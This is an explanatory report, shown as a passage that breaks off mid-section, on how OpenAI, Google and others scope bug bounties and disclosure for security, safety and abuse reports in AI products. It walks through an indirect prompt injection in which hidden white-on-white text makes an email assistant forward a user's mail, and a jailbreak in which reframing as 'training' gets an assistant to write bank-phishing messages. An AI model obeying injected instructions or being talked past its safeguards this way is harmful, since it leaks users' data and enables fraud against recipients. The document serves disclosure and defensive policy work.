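# How AI developers define security vulnerabilities, safety failures and abuse for outside reporting

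## Vulnerabilities, safety failures and abuse: the terms and how reports are handled

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic ask people outside the company to report problems in their products. Security researchers, academics and users report problems ranging from leaked data to offensive text. Each company publishes rules on which problems it accepts, where to send a report, whether it pays, and when the reporter may publish. These rules often use the categories of security vulnerabilities, safety failures and abuse, but companies define them differently.

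A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's protections, for example by reading data or taking actions without permission. A safety failure is harmful or unintended behavior by an AI system, whether or not anyone attacked it. Misuse is when someone uses a working product to cause harm, usually against its terms of use. Companies often prefer the broader word "abuse", which covers both misuse and manipulation of a product or its account controls, such as opening hundreds of free accounts to get around a usage limit.

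### Three reports about an email assistant

Consider an AI assistant that reads a person's email, summarizes it, drafts replies and can send them. Its developer receives three reports.

In one case, an assistant leaked a user's mail. A stranger had sent the user a message with hidden instructions, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox, the assistant read the message and forwarded the mail. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which inserted instructions displace the intended ones. It is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in material that the system reads for its user, as happened here.

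In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces prompt injection to the way large language models work. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a third party's message as one run of text. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of that text, and nothing in the process separates instructions from data.

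The leak harms the user and everyone whose letters were in the mailbox. The stranger is at fault, and the developer is partly at fault for giving a model that reads strangers' messages the power to send mail. That power is also what the developer can most easily fix. Under a rule that David C relays from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so the assistant could not send any while reading a stranger's message. The model would still confuse data with instructions, but the confusion would do less harm.

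Another report is about fraud. The assistant's own user asked for two hundred messages posing as a bank. The assistant refused at first, but wrote the messages after the user presented the request as a training exercise for bank staff. An input like this, which gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse, is a jailbreak. The user stayed within their own account and saw nobody else's data. The harm falls on the recipients, who may have no dealings with the developer. Most of the blame lies with the user, and some with the developer if the safeguard was easy to bypass.

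The fix the developer should make here depends on who is reporting. A victim who forwards one of the messages wants the account closed, while a researcher who sends in the wording used to trick the assistant wants a stronger safeguard. Neither fix removes the assistant's ability to write a convincing email from a bank, which real banks also need.

In the remaining report, a user asked the assistant to draft a reply to a relative's question about a heart drug, and the draft recommended twice the safe dose. Nobody tried to provoke the error, so there is no adversary. The relative may be harmed, and the developer is responsible, or shares responsibility with the user if the user sent the draft unread. The developer can train the model further, add a warning, or have the assistant decline questions about doses. There is probably no faulty line of code to correct, and the same request an hour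 later may produce sound advice.

The categories overlap because they use different criteria. A vulnerability depends on what someone was able to break, misuse on what a person intended, and a safety failure on how the system behaved. One event can meet all three, as when a stranger's hidden text makes the assistant send fraudulent messages from the user's account. The same wrong dose in an answer can also fall into different categories depending on its cause. It is the result of a prompt injection if an attacker planted it in a web page that the assistant read, and of a jailbreak if the user coaxed the assistant into giving it.

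Researchers have not agreed on the terms either. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and intentional attacks, including deliberate misuse, to security, so both the fraud and the leaked mail would be security problems. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes "misuse violations" for generative AI in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), according to a summary by the OECD. GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* uses "abuse attacks" for much the same thing. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and note only that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. They prefer "flaw" as an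 umbrella term for all such problems.

### The security tradition and the anti-abuse tradition

Computer security specialists traditionally define their task as protecting three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information. Integrity means that only people with permission can change information or alter what the system does. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. A vulnerability puts at least one of these at risk. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies deal with vulnerabilities, uses a slightly wider definition. Its publication *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines vulnerabilities as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, a flaw that lets an assistant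 forward private mail to strangers counts as a vulnerability even if no written rule forbids it.

The leaked mail is clearly a breach of confidentiality. The fraud campaign breaches none of the three properties as security teams usually understand them, because the user had permission to use the assistant, and it stayed available and revealed nothing confidential. The medical advice is a less clear case. In slides for NIST, Vassilev describes an integrity violation as an attack that causes incorrect model output. By that standard, the wrong dose is a security matter only if an attacker caused it.

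Anti-abuse work developed separately, at email providers, web hosts and online platforms dealing with spam, fraud and fake accounts. When a mail server delivers spam, it is normally working as designed and nobody has broken into it. Anti-abuse staff therefore look for patterns of conduct across many accounts, and they close accounts, slow down senders or block them. Spammers then open new accounts, so an anti-abuse team mostly tries to keep the volume of harm down, whereas a security team can close a report when a patch works.

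This split appears in an internet standard from May 1997. In *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions*, Crocker (1997) listed the email addresses that organizations should maintain. He assigned the SECURITY mailbox to network security and the ABUSE mailbox to customer relations, for reports of "inappropriate public behaviour". He listed no mailbox specifically for products that harm people without anyone misbehaving. A report of the wrong dose would probably have gone to SUPPORT, the mailbox for problems with a product or service.

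### From submission to publication

Security teams handle reports in a fairly settled way. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, adapted from the international standard ISO/IEC 30111, lists the phases as discovery, reporting, validation, prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment of the fix. Companies that pay for reports add further steps, and the leaked-mail report would go through all of them.

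The researcher submits the report through a web form, an email address or a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, companies that run reporting programs for others. A useful report includes the text of the hidden instruction, the steps that set off the leak, and evidence that mail left the account. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know the model, its version, the reporter's location and how the reporter reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems in that study collected only the model's name in a standard form.

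The next step is triage, in which a company employee or a contractor at the platform checks whether the problem is in scope, meaning that this program accepts it, and passes it to the right team. The definitions have much of their practical effect at this step. A program that covers only vulnerabilities would accept the report about the leaked mail and reject the one about the wrong dose, even if the dose was very dangerous.

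An engineer then tries to reproduce the leak by following the reporter's steps. CERT/CC warns that some reports give too little detail for this, and that others describe problems the company already knows about. The team therefore also checks for duplicates, and bounty programs commonly pay only the first person to report a problem. Duplicates are harder to recognize in a language model, because two researchers may exploit the same weakness by hiding quite different sentences in their test emails. Someone then has to decide whether to count that as one finding or two.

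The company also rates the leak's severity, usually by how much harm an attacker could do and how easily. A leak that needs no action from the victim would rank above one that needs the victim to click "approve". The rating affects how soon work begins, because few development teams have time to deal with every valid report at once. If the company pays for reports, the rating usually affects the amount too.

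The company may repair the problem with a patch, a workaround or a change of settings, and the reporter can confirm that the repair works. Some programs pay the reporter before the repair and others after it. Finally, the company, the reporter or both publish an account of the problem. Customers who run software on their own machines then have to install the fix themselves, but an AI assistant usually runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can apply the fix for everyone.

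### Coordinated disclosure, payment and safe harbor

Researchers and companies have long disagreed about when to publish flaws. A researcher who publishes a flaw before a fix exists informs attackers while users can do little to protect themselves. If nobody ever publishes it, users don't learn of the risk and the company has less reason to fix it quickly.

Under coordinated disclosure, the usual compromise, the reporter tells the company privately, keeps the finding confidential for a limited period (an embargo), and publishes once a fix is ready or the period ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, put the customary embargo at a few months, during which researchers could still warn other affected parties in private. Both work in AI safety research, and they contrast this custom with the open-ended confidentiality agreements that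 some AI bounty programs now require. A coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has done this work since 1988, can step in when several companies share a weakness or when one stops replying. A leak becomes more likely the longer the embargo lasts and the more parties know, and CERT/CC treats evidence that attackers are already exploiting a weakness as a strong reason to publish sooner.

AI companies differ in whether they pay for reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, sorted AI companies' disclosure documents by what they offer. A bug bounty pays for valid reports. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out what to report and under what rules, but offers no payment. Some companies publish neither, only a contact address with a few lines of text. The NCSC's policy for its own websites invites reports and states that it offers no monetary rewards.

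Bounty programmes and disclosure programmes can also cover jailbreaks. *From bugs to bypasses*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute produced with the NCSC, is about adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. The two bodies suggested principles for "Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes" and "Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes", as Professional Security reported.

Safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Researchers want it because testing a system's protections can look much like attacking it. Piao and colleagues describe the protection that disclosure policies offer as partial. A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other firms whose data the test exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful output breaches the developer's usage policies, and that safe harbor may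 not clearly apply where the company excludes jailbreaks from its security program. A good-faith researcher may therefore be protected when testing the mail leak on their own account but not when testing the fraud prompt.

### What AI changes

This routine was developed for conventional software, where the same input normally produces the same result. A language model usually selects each token partly at random, so a hidden instruction might trigger the mail leak in three runs out of ten. An engineer who tries it once and sees no leak has not disproved the report. Engineers have to repeat the test, and the company has to decide what failure rate it will act on. Piao and colleagues found that some companies exclude AI problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. That rule is workable for trivial errors but poor for the wrong dose, since a fault that appears once in a thousand conversations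 will still reach many people in a product with millions of users.

Flaws in AI models also have to be repaired differently from flaws in ordinary software. In SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack, someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database carries them out. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which ensure that the database never treats the contents of the field as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they don't distinguish commands from contents, and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that machine learning models in general are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so their weaknesses are often hard to locate precisely, yet can be easy to exploit. To change a model's behavior, a developer may have to retrain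 it, which takes time and can disrupt behavior that was satisfactory.

Retraining is not always necessary, however. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute, quoted in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026), say that safeguards include changes to the model itself and external tools such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can update a classifier without changing the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the claim that jailbreaks take long-term effort to fix, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of them from a few examples. This is compatible with David C's pessimism about prompt injection, because a known technique can be quick to block even though ruling out every future rewording of it may be impossible. A company can cite either point when it decides whether to accept a report.

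The harm may also lie entirely in the content. Piao and colleagues observe that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop working on an abusive letter. On one reading, AI is new mainly because people expect its makers to prevent more kinds of harm. They set out two positions on whether AI vulnerabilities need their own rules. The first is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, and existing policies already cover it. The second is that AI weaknesses need separate policies because they arise from rules a model has inferred from data and fall outside the usual accounts of what attackers do.

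The outcome-based view works well for the leaked mail but less well for the fraud messages and the wrong dose, where no data leaked and no one exceeded their permissions. To judge those reports, a company needs standards for what its product should refuse to write and how often it may be wrong, as well as staff who can tell a dangerous dose from a safe one.

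## OpenAI: from excluding model safety reports to paying for some of them

OpenAI (2023) launched a bug bounty on April 11, 2023, with rewards from $200 for low-severity findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones. It invited security researchers, ethical hackers and technology enthusiasts to look for flaws in its systems. Bugcrowd managed the submissions and payments.

The offer did not extend to what ChatGPT writes. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported at the launch that OpenAI wanted model safety issues on a separate form, because investigating them takes a great deal of specialist research. OpenAI set out the rule on the program's Bugcrowd page, between two warnings in capital letters not to skim it. Safety issues, in OpenAI's words, are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The page gives examples of what OpenAI would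 not accept:

- jailbreaks and other safety bypasses, such as getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code;
- hallucinations, such as getting the model to pretend to do bad things, to reveal secrets or to be a computer that executes code;
- code that the model runs inside its sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which ChatGPT executes Python programs.

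The exclusions for hallucinations and sandboxed code deal mostly with false alarms. A chatbot role-playing as a server may print a believable but fictitious list of files and passwords, which a newcomer could mistake for a break-in. OpenAI intentionally lets users run code in the sandbox, so anyone who claims to have escaped it must include the output of a standard command that prints the operating system's version. If the output shows a particular Linux version from 2016, the researcher is still inside. A jailbreak, by contrast, may show that a safeguard has failed.

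OpenAI would consider a problem with the content of prompts and responses only if it also had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in the program. A prompt that made the model write a scam email would not qualify, but one that made it reveal another customer's files presumably would.

Researchers could submit model safety findings through a feedback form. OpenAI did not pay for these reports, but it extended safe harbor to researchers who followed its policy. This partly addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's concern that legal protection may not clearly apply where a company leaves jailbreaks out of its security program.

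To keep the legal protection, researchers had to use only their own accounts, stop testing if they came across other people's data, and keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorized their release. OpenAI aimed to give that authorization within 90 days of receiving a report, but it did not promise that researchers could publish after that. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counted as a "vulnerability" under the confidentiality rule, so a researcher who wanted to publish one and keep the protection would have been wise to ask OpenAI first.

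In "very limited cases", OpenAI might also reward academic research on model safety, or on leaks of training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Researchers could submit their papers by email.

### Does the reason hold up?

OpenAI's reason, which concerns whether reported problems can be fixed, is a good one for some safety failures. Further training might make errors like the wrong dose rarer, but a bounty team could not easily confirm that the problem was gone.

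The reason applies less well to jailbreaks. An engineer can rerun the prompt that got the assistant to write fraudulent bank messages, and a classifier can often block it and close variants. OpenAI is right that blocking a prompt leaves the underlying weakness in place, since users will find other wordings. But the same is true of prompt injection, and OpenAI agreed in 2026 to pay for reports of it. OpenAI also pays for some jailbreaks privately. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological risks.

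OpenAI's reason is also a better justification for sending reports to a separate form than for not paying the people who submit them. OpenAI told researchers that the form would let its staff use their reports to improve the model. A report can be worth money for that purpose even if no single patch can resolve it, and OpenAI seems to accept this in its provision for academic papers. OpenAI probably also had a practical motive that it did not state. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something rude, so a $200 minimum would have attracted many near-identical claims. Avoiding those claims is a good reason not to pay for trivial jailbreaks, but only a weak reason to exclude serious ones from payment.

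In its security program, OpenAI offered payment and also promised a prompt first response, timely repairs, and credit for the first person to report a unique vulnerability that led to a change in code or configuration. It made no such promises to researchers who had to use the form. The promise of credit might not have covered problems fixed by retraining a model anyway, because retraining isn't clearly a change in code or configuration.

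Meanwhile the security program grew. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. The program had rewarded 209 submissions by then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), and 409 a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

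OpenAI (2026) announced a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, on March 25, 2026. It covers problems that pose meaningful risks of abuse or harm even if they do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reported that the new program runs on Bugcrowd under the security program's rules, with several additions.

Some of these additions apply to every report. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the problem must lie in the design or implementation of an active OpenAI product, and an attacker must be able to abuse it to cause material harm. There must also be clear steps to address it, because OpenAI wants to reward bug fixes, not requests for general product improvements. Researchers must use their own test accounts as the victims. Because the rules require an attacker,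 a report of the wrong dose would still earn nothing.

**Agent risks.** The longest clause covers agents, which are AI products that act for a user, such as by browsing websites or sending mail. SecurityWeek lists the Atlas browser, the coding tool Codex and Operator among them. OpenAI accepts attacks in which a third party's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The leaked mail is a clear example. This part of the clause protects both users and the people who write to them.

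OpenAI also accepts reports of one of its agents performing a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website at scale, a category that mainly protects the company itself. The announcement contains no example, but an agent that opened thousands of accounts would probably qualify. For any other potentially harmful action by an agent, a report must indicate "plausible and material harm". That wording is broad enough to cover harm to people who have never used an OpenAI product, such as the owner of a website that an agent damages.

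The clause also covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services such as email, databases and file storage. Quinn writes in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that OpenAI is looking for ways to trick or bypass these connections, for example to reach data without permission or act under someone else's account. Other companies run many of these services, and OpenAI requires researchers to follow those companies' terms, so testing the whole connection from agent to mailbox may need the mail provider's permission as well as OpenAI's.

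**Proprietary information.** OpenAI accepts reports of model outputs that return proprietary information "related to reasoning", and of vulnerabilities that expose its other proprietary information. These reports almost entirely benefit the company. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes rewards for protecting OpenAI's own security as mostly unrelated to harms to users.

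A leak of company secrets is a security issue under the traditional definition because it breaches confidentiality. OpenAI may have classified these leaks as a safety issue because the secrets can appear in a model's answers, and the 2023 rules excluded most problems with answers from the security program.

The **account and platform integrity** clause belongs to the anti-abuse tradition. It covers ways to bypass controls on automation, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, and evade restrictions, suspensions or bans. It protects OpenAI's resources directly and the public indirectly, since banning a fraudster achieves little if they can return the next day.

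Issues that let users reach features, data or functions beyond their authorized permissions go to the security program instead. Similar kinds of misuse can therefore fall under different programs. Someone who opens a hundred free accounts to avoid a usage limit has found a safety issue, because each account has only the access OpenAI gave it, while someone who unlocks paid features on one free account has found a security issue. OpenAI lists ban evasion under safety, although it could also count as a security issue because a ban withdraws permission. Quinn includes access beyond authorized permissions among the findings the safety program rewards, which contradicts OpenAI's announcement.

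OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for flaws outside these categories if they facilitate "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In its 2023 rules, OpenAI excluded model safety issues as a group and gave the lack of a "discrete" fix as a reason. Now a researcher can try to show that a particular issue has one.

Suggesting a fix is easier for some problems than for others. For the leaked mail, a researcher could propose that the assistant be unable to send messages while it reads a stranger's text. A model that often gives poor medical advice might need months of training, and an outsider who cannot see how OpenAI trained it would struggle to suggest the steps. The clause also refers only to users, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would count harm to the recipients of a fraudulent email, who may never have used its products.

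**Jailbreaks.** OpenAI states that jailbreaks are out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns on particular types of harm. It also excludes general content-policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as those that produce rude language or easily searchable information. On its own, that wording suggests that a jailbreak with a demonstrable impact might be accepted, but the program's Bugcrowd rules appear to be stricter. As quoted in *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, they exclude disallowed content because it is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". The researcher who tricked the assistant into writing bank messages therefore has only a small chance of a reward, through the case-by-case clause.

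OpenAI's safety and security teams triage the reports and may move them between the two programs "depending on scope and ownership". This helps researchers because a report need not fail just because it was filed in the wrong place. But the move can affect how much they earn, and OpenAI does not explain in the announcement what happens if a researcher disagrees with the move.

### Why data theft by prompt injection comes under safety

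The leaked mail is a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition and clearly a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI still puts "data exfiltration", the unauthorized removal of data, in its safety program when the attacker uses prompt injection. It has not explained this choice, but its rules suggest possible reasons.

One is the way the security program treats permissions. The assistant has the user's permission to read the mailbox and send mail, and the stranger never logs in to anything, so a check of the access controls might find nothing wrong. The fault is that the assistant acted on the stranger's instructions.

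Another possible reason is that the problems are fixed differently. If a stranger stole the mail through a faulty login page, a software engineer would fix the page. To stop a hijack, OpenAI may have to retrain the model, adjust a classifier or change what the agent can do without asking. The staff responsible for models may be better placed to do this, which is perhaps what OpenAI means by "ownership". Hijacks also succeed only some of the time, so they need a different standard of proof from most software bugs.

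These are reasonable grounds for choosing a team, but the victim's mail is leaked whichever team handles the report. On the outcome-based view that Piao and colleagues describe, the leak is a security vulnerability. The choice of program affects the researcher, because the safety program pays less and a security label can bring wider recognition. OpenAI lists confirmed vulnerabilities on a public page under CVE numbers, the security industry's identifiers for individual flaws, and credits reporters who ask for it. It announced no similar list for safety findings.

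### The 50% rule

For reports of a third party's text hijacking an agent, OpenAI requires the hijack to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. ITPro presents this as a condition for the whole program, but in OpenAI's announcement it applies only to this kind of attack. Other reports must meet a looser requirement, that the problem be consistently reproducible.

A threshold helps engineers tell whether a repair has worked. If an attack succeeds half the time and the repair does nothing, there is about a 3% chance that the attack will fail five times in a row. For an attack that succeeds 1% of the time, engineers would need about 345 failures in a row to be equally sure that the repair had worked.

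The announcement does not specify how many trials a researcher should run, and with only a few, the result depends heavily on chance. For example, a researcher might run ten independent trials and need at least five successes. If the attack's true success rate is p, the probability of passing is the sum, for k from 5 to 10, of C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways k of the ten trials can succeed. The table gives the results for this test and for one that requires ten successes in twenty trials.

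| True success rate | At least 5 successes in 10 trials | At least 10 successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 40% | 37% | 24% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% |

An attack that exactly meets OpenAI's standard would therefore fail the ten-trial test about 38% of the time, while one with a true success rate of 40% would pass about 37% of the time. Doubling the number of trials makes weak attacks less likely to pass, but has little effect on how often an attack right at the threshold passes.

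Researchers can also repeat the test until they get the result they want. If an attack's true success rate is 30%, someone who runs five batches of ten attempts has a 56% chance that at least one batch will pass. Reporting only a passing batch would make the attack look much more reliable than it is. OpenAI would need to run its own trials, or ask for a record of every attempt, to rule this out.

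The success rate also depends on the conditions of the test. A hidden instruction may work when the user asks for a summary of the inbox but fail when the user asks about one message. It may also stop working when OpenAI updates the model, so a researcher and an engineer could both measure correctly and get different rates.

A more serious objection is that rare successes can do great harm at scale. OpenAI reported more than 400 million weekly users in March 2025. Suppose an attacker's message reached the agents of one in a thousand of them, or 400,000 people, and the hijack worked 1% of the time. About 4,000 people would lose their data to an attack that falls far short of the threshold. An attacker can also keep trying against one person. If each message has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred messages have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Filters may catch such a campaign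 earlier, but then the filters should be assessed too, and a fixed success-rate threshold does not assess them.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the 50% requirement far too high for similar reasons. It adds that a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. The 50% rule does not cover jailbreaks, though the argument is sound for them because an attacker can retry in private and see each answer.

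The post also quotes a more flexible rule from the program's Bugcrowd page, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is still high and the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. This rule could admit the 1% attack, although it is hard to reconcile with the announcement. Proving that the attack works would also be laborious, because a researcher would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing even one success, and more to estimate the rate with any confidence.

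### Rewards and later changes

SecurityWeek reported that the safety program pays researchers up to $7,500 for high-severity, consistently reproducible issues that come with clear steps for dealing with them. OpenAI sets the amounts at its discretion. Gend's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, a marketing blog post, says critical findings can earn up to $100,000, but that was the maximum in the separate security program, as Quinn's comparison of the two shows.

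Few researchers have received anything so far. A few days after the launch, Quinn found two rewarded vulnerabilities on the program's Bugcrowd page, with an average payout of $500. The security program had rewarded 417 vulnerabilities, with an average payout of $590.95 over the previous three months. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later reported six safety rewards and a three-month average of $250. The program's minimum is $250, so every reward in that period must have been $250. The post dates the start of the program to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it publicly, so OpenAI may have run it privately at first.

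The post suggests that the count is low most likely because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but possibly because too few people know about the program or because OpenAI accepts too little to save money. The reproducibility rules may also exclude some real attacks, and OpenAI may have moved others to the security program. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because, as the post points out, OpenAI does not disclose what it has accepted and rejected, or why.

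OpenAI raised its security rewards on November 2, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the middle of the range for a finding rated medium, high or critical is now, on average, over four times what it was. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base maximum for exceptional findings is still $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to about $172,000. OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports and to regular contributors, and it plans short campaigns that pay extra for testing new features. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* puts the bonus for a reproducible demonstration at 15%.

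Neither outlet reported a change to the safety program, which leaves its rewards further behind those of the security program. Before November, the ordinary range for security findings ended at $6,500, slightly below the safety program's $7,500 maximum. Clubic relays OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward for reporting it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577 with bonuses. If the safety maximum still applies, a researcher who hijacks the agent in the same account and gets it to leak the user's mail can earn at most about a seventh of that, unless OpenAI moves the report to the security program.

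## Google: abuse as a reward category, content as a feedback matter

Google began paying for abuse reports years before it extended rewards to generative AI. Its bug bounty, the Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), has run since 2010. *Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse* (Brown and Henson, 2018) formally invited researchers on August 15 of that year to report ways of getting past Google's defenses against abuse, fraud and spam. Brown and Henson, who worked in Trust & Safety, the department that deals with such conduct, described these techniques as "not strictly security vulnerabilities" and said Google had already been rewarding reports of some of them for two years.

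Their examples included bypassing account recovery at scale, finding services open to brute-force attacks (where an attacker tries passwords or codes until one works), getting around restrictions on sharing content, and buying from Google without paying. A single spam email, malware link or forbidden post did not qualify, and users were to keep reporting those through each product's own channels. Brown and Henson explained that valid reports tended to lead to changes in a product's code rather than the removal of a single piece of content.

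### How Google defines and rates abuse

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google says a security vulnerability requires it to close a loophole, whereas abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", a phrase that Piao, Li and Woods borrowed for the title of their study.

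One of Google's examples is a social app that lets people upload their contacts to see which friends already use it. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could submit a very long list of phone numbers and learn which ones belong to users. Removing the lookup would stop the spammer but also take away a feature people want, so Google's remedy is a quota. With a hypothetical cap of 5,000 lookups a day, most people would never notice the limit, while a spammer with 10 million numbers would need 2,000 accounts to check them all in one day.

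Google also keeps the 2018 distinction between a method of abuse and a single case of it. A technique for changing a business's rating on Google Maps with fake reviews that Google's systems miss would qualify, but a tip that a particular business probably has fake reviews would not.

Google set the reward by combining the probability of an attack with its impact:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
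|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| **Medium probability** | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| **Low probability** | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Credit only |

Impact covers privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, as well as the number of users at risk. Probability depends on what the attacker needs beforehand, such as a victim's ID or access to the victim's device, and on how likely the victim is to notice. An attack that anyone could run unnoticed against millions of accounts would rate high on both, placing it in the top left corner. If the attacker first had to get each victim's phone, both ratings would probably fall.

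Google warned researchers that abuse reports may take longer to assess because, to judge probability, its staff have to review the existing defenses and study what motivates likely abusers. Security rewards depended mainly on the type of bug and the sensitivity of the product. Google offered up to $101,010, before any bonus for quality, for a bug that let someone run their own code on its most sensitive servers. This was more than seven times the maximum for abuse.

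### The AI criteria of October 2023

*Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) announced rewards for reporting problems in generative AI on October 26, 2023. Google handled these reports within its abuse program. It published the criteria the same day (Google, 2023), drawing on the work of its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses.

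| Type of attack | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Injections that victims cannot see and that change their account or property; injections into tools whose answers drive decisions directly affecting victims; extraction of a model's initial instructions, if these contain sensitive information | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other false or forbidden content in the reporter's own session |
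| Training data extraction | Recovery of sensitive, non-public data | Recovery of public or nonsensitive data |
| Manipulating models | Hidden triggers or tampered training data, if the model's output changes a victim's account or data | Cases with no such change |
| Adversarial perturbation (inputs that make a model misjudge) | Reliable misclassification in a security control that an attacker can exploit | Wrong outputs with no convincing route to harm |
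| Model theft | The exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Inexact copies, or copies of models that are not confidential |

Google usually required either a victim other than the reporter or a loss of its own secrets. The leaked mail from the email assistant would probably have qualified, because the hidden instruction made the assistant send messages from the victim's account. The wrong dose would not have qualified, because it was the assistant's own mistake, but it might have if an attacker had planted it in a tool that people use to make medical decisions. The fraudulent bank messages harm people too, but in their own inboxes, outside the session in which the user wrote the prompt, and Google counted that prompt as a jailbreak.

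### "Already possible with other tools"

Google also rejected reports of harmful uses of its AI products that were "already possible with other tools". Its two examples were finding a vulnerability in open-source software, which people can do with publicly available analysis tools, and getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer is already online.

The case for this rule is that a safeguard prevents only the harm that an attacker could not easily cause some other way. If a free website gives the same answer just as quickly, the model's refusal delays an attacker by only a few seconds, so paying someone to report a way around it would do little for safety.

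The bank messages are a harder case. Anyone with a word processor can write a fraudulent message, so on a literal reading the rule would exclude the report even if Google accepted jailbreaks. But if a fraudster needs 15 minutes to write and personalize each message, 200 messages would take 50 hours, and the assistant might produce them in a few minutes. The fraud was possible before, but fewer people would have tried it when it took that much work. Google recognizes this kind of difference in its contacts example, where a single lookup is harmless and the danger comes from the number of lookups. A better test would be how much time, money or skill the product saves an attacker compared with the next best tool.

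The comparison also has to be repeated as models improve. Google's rules of March 2025 still included the exclusion, with the same two examples. That October, two Google vice presidents responsible for security wrote in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the company's own AI-based projects had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used, well-tested software (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). If a model can find flaws that the public tools missed, finding a vulnerability in open-source software is no longer a safe example of something people can do just as well without AI.

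### The first year and the case against paying for jailbreaks

In the first year, researchers sent Google more than 140 reports about generative AI products, according to its 2024 review, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to mitigate the problem, a rate similar to that of Google's wider program. Google paid more than $50,000, which averages a little over $2,000 per report that led to a mitigation, if all the money went to those reports.

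Many researchers were working on problems that Google had excluded, especially jailbreaks. Google agreed that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and gave three reasons for leaving them out.

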